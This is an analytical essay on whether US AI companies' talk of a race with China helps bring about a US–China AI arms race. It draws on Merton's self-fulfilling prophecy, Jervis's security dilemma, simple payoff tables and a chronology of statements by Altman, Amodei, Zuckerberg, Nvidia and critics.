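# Does AI companies' talk of a race with China help cause a US–China AI arms race?

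## What the claim says and what would make it true

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that called for slower AI development and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Asked about the essay two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

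Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek are among the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Several of the American labs have presented AI as a contest with China that one side will win, and American politicians talk similarly. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" the day after Amodei's essay and the day before Guo's reply. The question is whether this race rhetoric helps cause an AI arms race between the two countries, or only describes a rivalry that would exist even if the companies kept quiet.

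Critics take the first view. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, wrote that the labs' rhetoric "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, suspect that the race metaphor is a belief that "makes itself true through the actions it inspires". These are claims about cause and effect, and they commit the critics to more than the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" suggests.

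### Merton's definition

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay with that title. He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which makes the false idea come true. His best-known example is a bank run. A rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, and depositors hurry to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps all its deposits in the vault, so the bank fails because people believed the rumour.

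Applied to AI, the definition yields three conditions:

1. The claim of a race was false, or a good deal exaggerated, when the companies made it.
2. The talk changed what somebody did, whether in Washington, in Beijing or in the labs.
3. The changed behaviour made the claim true.

"Exaggerated" is a looser test than Merton's "false", but it seems fairer here because the United States and China plainly competed in technology before any head of an AI lab spoke of a race.

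The first condition needs a date, because a claim could be false in 2023 and true in 2026. A fierce race in 2026 would not show that the claim was true in 2023, since a correct forecast and a self-fulfilling one both end in the predicted event. Merton warned that the prophet will point to the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the beginning. Testing the claim requires finding out what China was doing, and meant to do, when the talk began.

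The second condition requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the companies had said something else. That is hard because much else was going on. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and these controls may have influenced Beijing more than any essay or interview did. They count as an effect of race rhetoric only to the extent that the rhetoric helped bring them about or keep them in place.

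The third condition is that the claim that comes true must be the one people made. If American talk of a race to superhuman AI led China to subsidise chip factories, the two countries would compete harder in chips, but the prophecy of a race to superhuman AI would remain unfulfilled.

Merton also described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction changes behaviour so that the predicted thing never happens. Race rhetoric usually combines two predictions, that a race is on and that China may win it. People who warn of a Chinese lead hope the warning will prompt action that prevents one. So the same speech could help prevent a Chinese lead, as the speaker intends, while also making the prediction of a race come true.

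Even if the first condition fails, critics can make a weaker charge, that talk sped up a race already under way or made it more dangerous. That would still count as helping to cause an arms race, although Merton's term would no longer fit.

### Three contests under one name

People use the word "race" for at least three contests, and what counts as winning differs in each.

One race is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all domains. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The usual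 Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese plan or statement that promotes it may not refer to human-level machines.

One side may be able to win this contest outright. The argument is that AI capable of doing AI research would help build its successor, which would be even better at the research, and so on. A lead of a few months would eventually grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The winner-take-all framing of AI depends on this argument.

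Arbel and Tokson doubt the winner-take-all argument because they expect diminishing returns, with bottlenecks in hardware and electricity, and think knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. Their best example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. But Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His report supports the argument's claim that progress speeds up. It leaves open whether the leader would pull further ahead, because the gaps between leading labs need not widen if they all speed up in the same way.

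Military AI is a separate matter. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that it "is going to be a race" and that speed wins. Arbel and Tokson see no finish line in military AI. A new weapon gives its owner an advantage only until the other side copies or counters it. The only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival or threaten it into permanent submission, which is not what most people mean by winning a race.

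The economic contest is about who sells AI and who uses it. Arbel and Tokson find that AI has few of the network effects that let early leaders in other digital markets keep their customers, and that users switch between models based on price and convenience. Chinese companies already offer powerful models that are often cheaper than American ones. On this account, an American lead would be valuable in the same way as a lead in any other large industry, and one country could gain without ruining the other.

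A claim about "the AI race" can be false of one of these contests and true of another. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Even so, Chinese and American companies could be competing hard for customers, and both armies could be buying AI as fast as they can. Speakers often switch between these meanings. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, for instance, says that whichever country has the largest "AI ecosystem" will gain both economic and military benefits. The commentator Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) on which capabilities, by how much and for how long a country would "lead in AI".

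The slide matters because Merton's conditions must all hold for the same race. Evidence that China wants AI in its factories does not show that it was racing to AGI all along, and evidence that it had no AGI programme in 2023 does not show that there was no rivalry. The critics' claim is most distinctive, and most worrying if true, in the version where a commercial rivalry that both countries could tolerate turns into a race to superintelligence because one side kept saying that such a race had already begun.

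### Fear and ambition

Long before AI, international relations scholars used the idea of a security dilemma to explain how frightened states arm against each other. One state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that the dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, because waiting is then dangerous, and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, because a rival's precautions then look like plans to attack.

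AI does badly on the second count. The same chips and models can serve a hospital or an air force, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are imprecise. Opinions differ on the first count. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers and so make an opponent's nuclear deterrent useless. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. The fear alone might make governments quick to use force.

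Not every rivalry is a security dilemma. In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how rivalries turn dangerous. In the spiral model, the other state is mainly afraid. Threats and build-ups frighten it further, so it builds up in turn, and the first state, knowing its own intentions are peaceful, takes this as proof of aggression. The standard example is Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, the other state is ambitious, and weakness or hesitation invites it to push harder. The standard example is Hitler's Germany in the 1930s. The two models imply opposite policies, because reassurance calms a frightened state but encourages an ambitious one, while firmness alarms the first and restrains the second.

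Critics of race rhetoric make arguments similar to the spiral model. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for leaving the security dilemma out of an essay on the risks of AI, and argues that his emphasis on hostility towards China makes the danger he fears more likely. In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they hold a large advantage in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. This reasoning is closer to the deterrence model. Amodei's own view does not fit neatly into either model. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but also asks the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

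Jervis thought either of his models could apply, depending on what the adversary wants, which is what each side finds hardest to see. A Chinese build-up after American chip controls fits both models equally well, because a frightened China would build up in response and an ambitious China would have done so anyway.

### A game with numbers

A simple game shows when talk can matter. Suppose each government can either restrain its AI development or race. The numbers below are invented and give the value of each outcome to one side. The other side faces the same table.

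| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This side races** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both governments, and holding back alone is the worst. A sensible government's choice therefore depends on the probability, *p*, that it thinks the other will race. On average, restraint is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 4 − 4*p*, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/3.

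Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Both sides restraining and both sides racing are each stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the US will race. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3.2 for Beijing and racing 2.8, so it restrains. If American statements raise its estimate to 2 in 5, the payoff from restraint falls to 2.4 and from racing to 2.6, so it races. If Washington can follow this reasoning, it now has reason to race too. All three of Merton's conditions hold in this example, since neither side was going to race until the talk began.

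The speakers are companies but the players are governments, so the example assumes that Beijing treats a lab chief's statements as evidence of what Washington will do, or that Washington acts on what it hears from the labs, and neither is certain.

Talk can also change the payoffs. Suppose winner-take-all talk convinces a government that being left behind would mean permanent subjection, worth −6 instead of 0. Restraint is now worth 4 − 10*p*, and racing is the better choice when *p* exceeds 1/9. The government that put the chance at 1 in 5 and held back will now race, although it has learned nothing new about the other side's plans. Jervis, who used a game of the same kind in his 1978 article, argued that states cooperate more easily when being exploited does them little harm. Talk of permanent domination makes exploitation seem more harmful, and so makes cooperation harder.

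Change one different number and the story collapses. Let racing alone be worth 5, and leave the other payoffs as they were at first. Restraint is still worth 4 − 4*p*, but racing is worth 5 − 3*p*, which is higher whatever *p* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2, though both would have preferred the 4 they could have had together. Reassuring words don't help here and alarming words do no harm. The claim that there is a race was true from the start, and the first of Merton's conditions fails. (This holds for a single round. Over many rounds, and with some way to check who is cheating, restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, and this is one reason why proposals to slow AI down dwell on verification.)

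The two sides' payoffs can also differ. Suppose China values racing alone at 5 and the United States values it at 3. China then races whatever the United States does, and the best American response is to race too, which yields 2 instead of 0. This is a simple version of the deterrence model. The same reasoning applies with the countries swapped, and a Chinese official who reads an American plan that sets "dominance" as its goal may well conclude that the United States will race regardless and that China should too.

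### Which game the two countries are in

Much of the dispute over race rhetoric is about these payoffs. People who see an assurance game will think careless talk of a race is dangerous, while those who see a prisoner's dilemma will think it is harmless, or useful for alerting a complacent public.

The winner-take-all framing complicates this division because it can change the value of racing alone, which is what separates the two games. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, racing alone is worth far more than 3, at least to a government that wants dominance or cannot trust anyone else with it. Once that value passes 4, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So talk changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma only if the governments would have recognized the value of winning without being told. The American companies' talk created the dilemma if Chinese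 leaders took the winner-take-all view from it, but not if they would have reached that view themselves by watching the technology.

Fear of the technology itself favors restraint, though less strongly than one might expect. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race, unlike older arms races, could end with humans losing control of the technology altogether. If this danger cuts the value of a race between both sides in the first table from 2 to −1, restraint beats racing by exactly 1 point whatever the other side does. But a rival who races alone might lose control too, and the side that held back would also suffer. If that side's payoff also drops by three points, from 0 to −3, the threshold returns to 1/3. The danger is therefore a reason to hold back only to the extent that joining the race would increase it.

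Amodei's position resembles an assurance game in that he would slow down if the other side did. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also requires that a slowdown not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He wants the limits on chips to stay.

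China's government may not see this as the upper left corner of the table. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked in the ABC News report what cooperation on safety would involve if the United States kept restricting China's access to advanced computing power. Suppose mutual restraint on those terms keeps China in second place and is worth only 2.5 to it, with the other payoffs as in the first table. Then racing is better for China whether the United States restrains (3 against 2.5) or races (2 against 0). The terms on offer would put China in a prisoner's dilemma even if it had no wish to dominate, and regardless of what American companies said.

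## What American AI companies have said about a race with China

American companies' statements about China mix four claims, and each needs different evidence. One is that Chinese companies are closing a technical gap with American ones. Another is that China is racing to AGI, which is a claim about what the Chinese government or its labs want. Some speakers also say that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will gain a lasting advantage, and some say that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. None of these claims implies the others. For example, DeepSeek could match OpenAI's models even if the Chinese government cared mainly about factories, and a Chinese lead could do harm even if it lasted only a year. The claim about AGI fits Merton's definition best because it concerns China's intentions, which talk of a race might change.

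*When the Chips are Down*, an unpublished paper dated 28 April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to promote policies from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu drew on the paper for much of her Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which covers the period from the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan to spring 2026. She compares testimony, advertisements, essays and policy submissions with what each speaker wanted from Washington and what contracts, investments or appointments the speaker's circle obtained. This method is good at exposing interests, but it can't show that Washington would have acted differently if the companies had kept quiet. A collection of race talk also doesn't show how often the same companies spoke about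 China in other ways.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It funded two think tanks that Liu says appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a column hostile to Anthropic, lists Tarbell among organisations that share the company's worries and asks who is paying for the coverage. The funding doesn't suggest an obvious slant in Liu's article, though, because the article criticises ideas that the foundation's grantees helped to spread.

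### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

The earliest company claim in this history that China was racing to AGI is also the worst supported. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When the officials asked for a source, he answered, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he made similar claims in several meetings and promised proof that never came. Officials investigated and found no evidence of such a project, and one of them told the magazine that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

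Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, goes further and writes that the official concluded Altman had "made it all up", but that is a paraphrase. The official's quoted words concern how Altman used the claim and leave open whether Altman believed it. The only source for the episode is one magazine's reporting about meetings nine years earlier, which the retellings don't independently confirm. Failing to find a secret programme doesn't prove there was none, although one on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have been hard to hide from people whose job was to look for it.

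According to Kanchwala, Altman stressed national competition when he spoke to government officials, but stressed the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination when he spoke to audiences who cared about safety.

The New Yorker also reported on what OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". In 2017 Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, mused about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, for instance in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, called it a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to fund OpenAI, according to Landymore. Clark added that this made refusing to pay "kind of dangerous". As he described it, OpenAI would deliberately create a situation in which no government could safely refuse to fund it. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened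 to quit. The company replied that the talks were about frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Its reply did not address Altman's claim about China. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, stood by its account.

On this evidence, the Manhattan Project claim looks false for 2017, so it probably meets the first of Merton's conditions. But at least one of the officials who heard the claim saw it as a sales pitch, so in this episode by itself, it failed to persuade. Seven years later, a congressional commission recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI, though Altman's meetings may have had nothing to do with that.

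### From Facebook to the "AI War"

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), warned the Senate in 2018 of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He was testifying after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and senators were considering new rules. If America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was talking about competition in consumer technology, not AGI. Transformer calls the warning a jarring contrast with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years before, a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government.

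Military contractors wanted government spending more than they wanted freedom from rules. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, said of American AI that "we have to dominate and set the rule of law". Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He said the country that could "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting" would win. Palantir received contracts worth up to $10 billion in these years, and Scale received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

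In 2021 a federal commission on AI and national security, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission's members as mostly industry insiders. WIRED later traced the October 2022 chip controls to a group of people that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. The controls came a month before ChatGPT and well before most of the public statements that critics now quote from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those statements can't have started the controls, though they may have helped to keep or tighten them.

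After releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI at first took a cooperative public position. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever suggested that the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects, according to HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力*. Altman took a different tone in his July 2024 Washington Post article, "Who will control the future of AI?" He presented a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies lead in AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He asked for better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, and clearer rules on exports. He was still open to an international agency.

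Two other essays from 2024 brought the winner-take-all framing to a wide audience. Dario Amodei proposed his entente strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

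Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post on the day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code in the advertisement led to a letter in which he warned of China's growing capabilities and of America falling behind, and gave a five-point plan for winning.

That March, OpenAI sent the administration its suggestions for what became the AI Action Plan. The company wrote that the right policies could ensure that AI "built on democratic principles continues to prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. It gave competition with China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government, and relax copyright limits on training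 data. Some of these proposals have little to do with China. A company that wants to train on copyrighted books would want to do so even if China had no AI industry. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, calls the merging of economic and security goals in the name of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it earns them government patronage.

By then politicians needed little prompting to talk about a race with China. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The senators were blunter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz, "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, "we want to win against China". They may have learned to speak this way from the companies or from a decade of quarrels over trade and telecoms, but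 a company that stopped talking about a race in 2025 would not have ended such talk in Washington.

### Milder words in 2026

In February 2026, Altman told the broadcaster CNBC that Chinese progress was "remarkable", with Chinese companies "near the frontier" in some areas and behind in others. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told CNBC that American companies should "worry a little bit" about the subsidies their Chinese competitors receive. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026) quotes both remarks. Neither remark, as quoted, concerns AGI, but the article adds in its own words that the two countries are pushing to lead in it. Reporting like this can turn a claim that China is catching up into a claim that China is racing to AGI, even if no one at a company said so.

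OpenAI continued to use the language of rival systems. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), it described its own work as building "democratic AI" and announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China.

Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August, "The future is for everyone", was less conciliatory than Altman's remarks. Rendall and colleagues quote him on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". This went further than his 2018 request that senators not hold American companies back.

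On 12 September, the day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Altman said that Trump and China's president Xi Jinping should both get the Nobel Peace Prize if they agreed a deal on AI. *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026) reports that he told Fortune even "some shared standards and testing" would be a wonderful accomplishment. He seems even more confident in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), where he says, "This is like a one-page document." Altman still talked about a race, but now as a reason to cooperate, arguing that neither country should risk losing control of AI in a contest to dominate it.

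Nine days later, OpenAI asked the US government to lead work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI, including AI that improves itself (ChinaTechNews, *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, 2026). The next day, Capelouto reported that an OpenAI executive was "cautiously optimistic" about working with China and called communication a "starting place" (*OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China*, 2026).

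### Anthropic, Nvidia and the finish line

Anthropic has pushed for limits on chip exports more persistently than the other labs. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if the United States lets it build powerful AI first. According to Wilcox, he has lobbied the Commerce Department and testified to Congress for these limits, and has compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison is based on the assumption that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and is not evidence of whether Beijing is trying to build AGI.

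In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that ranked above most American ones, and let anyone download it. Some in the industry blamed Anthropic for turning the Trump administration against such open models. Amodei replied that he opposed chip sales to China, not open models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of "illicitly" extracting its models' abilities by distillation (training one model on the output of another). Distillation is fairly common in the industry, and the dispute is about doing it on a large scale and against a company's rules. If the accusation is right, China has caught up partly by copying, which would show that Chinese labs want good models at low cost but would be little evidence of whether Beijing wants AGI.

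On 30 November, Amodei went further and asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argued that stricter controls would help the United States keep its lead, and that the lead would let companies develop their models more carefully. Trump has cited the same danger, that China might close the gap, but as a reason for lighter rules.

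Amodei also announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial in a race" where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports the remark alongside his support for three bills to tighten chip exports. He was referring to American competitors, and an American lab that worries about being overtaken by them has reason to hurry even if no Chinese lab is close.

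Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, disagrees about the controls and about what winning means. It has called export controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, agreed. He considers the race won when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". According to Transformer, selling chips to China helps a rival if the race is to reach AGI and AGI is near, but if the race is for market share, refusing to sell leaves customers to Chinese suppliers.

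Each company's view of the race suits its business. Nvidia earns money when China buys chips. Anthropic earns nothing from chip sales and competes with cheap Chinese models, and Wilcox charges that its business depends on keeping its models closed and expensive. The two companies' interests conflict, and a company can be right about something that benefits it, so we can't tell from their interests alone which of them is right. Meta's position is less clear. Zuckerberg wants to slow rivals, but a trade association that represents Meta, Amazon and Microsoft has resisted stronger export controls.

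### Who made which claim

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| China is catching up | Zuckerberg (2018), Wang (to Congress and in his 2025 letter), Altman (February 2026) |
| China is racing to AGI | Altman (2017, as the New Yorker reported); Aschenbrenner predicted it (2024) |
| Whoever is first wins lastingly | Aschenbrenner (2024); Amodei, as a hope for an alliance of democracies (2024) |
| A Chinese lead would be dangerous | Altman (2024), OpenAI (March 2025), Wang (January 2025), Amodei (2024 to 2026), Karp |

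Of the claims American AI companies have made about China, the rarest is that it is racing to build AGI, which is also the claim that matters most for a self-fulfilling race. According to the New Yorker, Altman said in 2017 that the Chinese government had an AGI programme. Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI, expected the Chinese Communist Party to "[wake] up to AGI", which implies that it had not yet done so. The companies usually said that China was close behind and that a Chinese win would be terrible. A listener could easily conclude that China was running the same race, and according to Liu many policymakers did. But critics who accuse the companies of inventing a Chinese race to AGI have little to quote. They have a better case if they say that the companies left officials to infer that there was one.

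OpenAI's message has changed the most. It spoke of a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017, an international inspectorate in 2023, a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI in 2024 and 2025, and a one-page deal with Beijing in 2026. Altman reportedly told different audiences different things from the start, so some of this may reflect a change of audience rather than a change of view. Brockman's position has changed at least as much. In August 2025 he helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In November 2026 he and Altman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

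Anthropic still supports denying rivals chips, but it has changed what it wants to do with the resulting lead. Under the 2024 entente strategy, the allies would scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals chips. By late 2026, Amodei wanted the same denial so that American companies would have room to go slower. Anyone in Beijing who looked only at Anthropic's position on chips would have seen no change, or a change for the worse.

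Altman has turned against a winner-take-all outcome, at least when the winner is a company. HK01, citing The Information, reports that at a staff meeting in October 2026 he described three ways the AI race might end: a global regulator, a merger of the leading labs, or a breakthrough by one company that could even let it disable its rivals' hardware. He called the last one terrible, but admitted that OpenAI could not easily stop competing for the technical lead.

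## The critics' case that race talk brings the race about

The critics' case goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a short University of Cambridge paper written a few months after the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In it, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an "AI race narrative" from those of an actual race. The narrative can do harm without a race, because a lab that believes a rival is six months behind may skip safety tests even if the rival is working on something else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about such corner-cutting and about a higher risk of conflict. They also granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as competition for a small pool of researchers and China's new ambitions.

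Other early critics also feared carelessness most. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, argued that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) summarised a Foreign Affairs article as arguing that the real danger for each country was a rush to deploy unsafe systems because everyone perceived a race.

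Later critics added that talk of a race could turn China into a competitor. Ó hÉigeartaigh made this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which appeared in 2025 and became a book chapter in 2026. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But he also finds it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He calls China's part in the race a fiction, and the fiction is dangerous partly because a lasting advantage might be possible. The Wire China makes a related claim in its headline, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

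The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence behind the congressional commission's 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project. The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends that the United States race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report gives no evidence for this. The commission may have known things it could not publish, but one would expect it to publish some evidence for its top recommendation.

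If China was not racing, the critics need to explain how American talk could make it start. Talk could do this in four main ways, and each needs different evidence.

### Beijing hears the labs

Werner points out that Chinese leaders can also hear what the labs tell American officials. If those leaders accept that a country left behind in AI will be permanently subject to the interests and values of the countries ahead, they would have reason to catch up. If they couldn't, they would have reason to stop everyone else, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan. Werner warns that a China which took the threat seriously "might well attempt to pre-emptively take Taiwan". She connects the fear to the "century of humiliation", the Chinese name for the period before 1949 when foreign powers dominated the country.

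This route can fail at several points. Chinese officials have to notice the statements and think the speakers mean them, though at least one American official who heard Altman's claims in 2017 took them for a sales pitch. They also have to believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly near. Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. They use this to argue that a preventive war is unlikely for now, but a government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction also won't start racing just because an American executive talks about it. Once there is concrete evidence, it may be enough to persuade Beijing without such talk.

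Rendall and colleagues nevertheless write that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. Their source is Werner's essay, and Werner reasons from what a sensible Chinese leadership would do, not from anything China's leadership is known to have done. Two of the main critical works therefore rely on the same untested inference that the narrative could push China to race.

The best evidence that American race talk pushes China to pursue AGI would be a Chinese document, such as a leader's speech or a budget request, that cites American executives as a reason to do so. Without one, timing could help. If Chinese policy changed soon after a burst of American race talk, and there was no new chip rule or startling model in those months, the talk would be the most likely cause, but such months are rare. The idea that the talk influences China looks weaker the longer China hears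 about a race to AGI and carries on with other plans. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, published in 2025 after at least a year of loud American race talk, does not mention AGI.

### Washington acts and Beijing reacts

Race talk could also influence China through American policy. Companies persuade American officials that the country is in a race, the officials restrict exports or announce a drive for dominance, and Beijing responds to those policies. This could happen even if no Chinese official read an essay by Amodei or believed in superintelligence. It is probably a more reliable mechanism, since governments tend to watch what a rival does more closely than what its executives say.

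Werner describes a feedback loop of this kind. After the American chip controls of October 2022, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in semiconductors, and sped up work on its own chipmaking tools. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. But that was the third such state fund in a decade, and the programme began well before the controls. The retaliation also concerned chips, so it shows that American policy can provoke China but is little evidence of whether China took up the goal of superhuman AI.

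The evidence conflicts on how much company talk influenced Washington. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, ideas of imminent AGI and decisive strategic advantage became popular in American policy circles. It cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that the Biden team had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". In the same month, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing to superintelligence had "not yet significantly influenced" American military and industrial policy, which they thought still aimed mainly for a general technological lead over China. Both accounts could be right if officials worried about AGI in private but made policy for the broader contest, though then the talk of AGI changed less than the critics suggest.

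Companies also lobbied partly because of competition. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces the chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware, and to the gradual choice of China as the main target.

The Trump administration then kept the slogan but changed the policy, letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues concede that this does not look like a government consistently bent on racing. If "beat China" can justify both withholding chips and selling them, the slogan alone can't determine chip policy. A critic could answer that both administrations shared the goal of winning, and that Beijing reacts to that goal.

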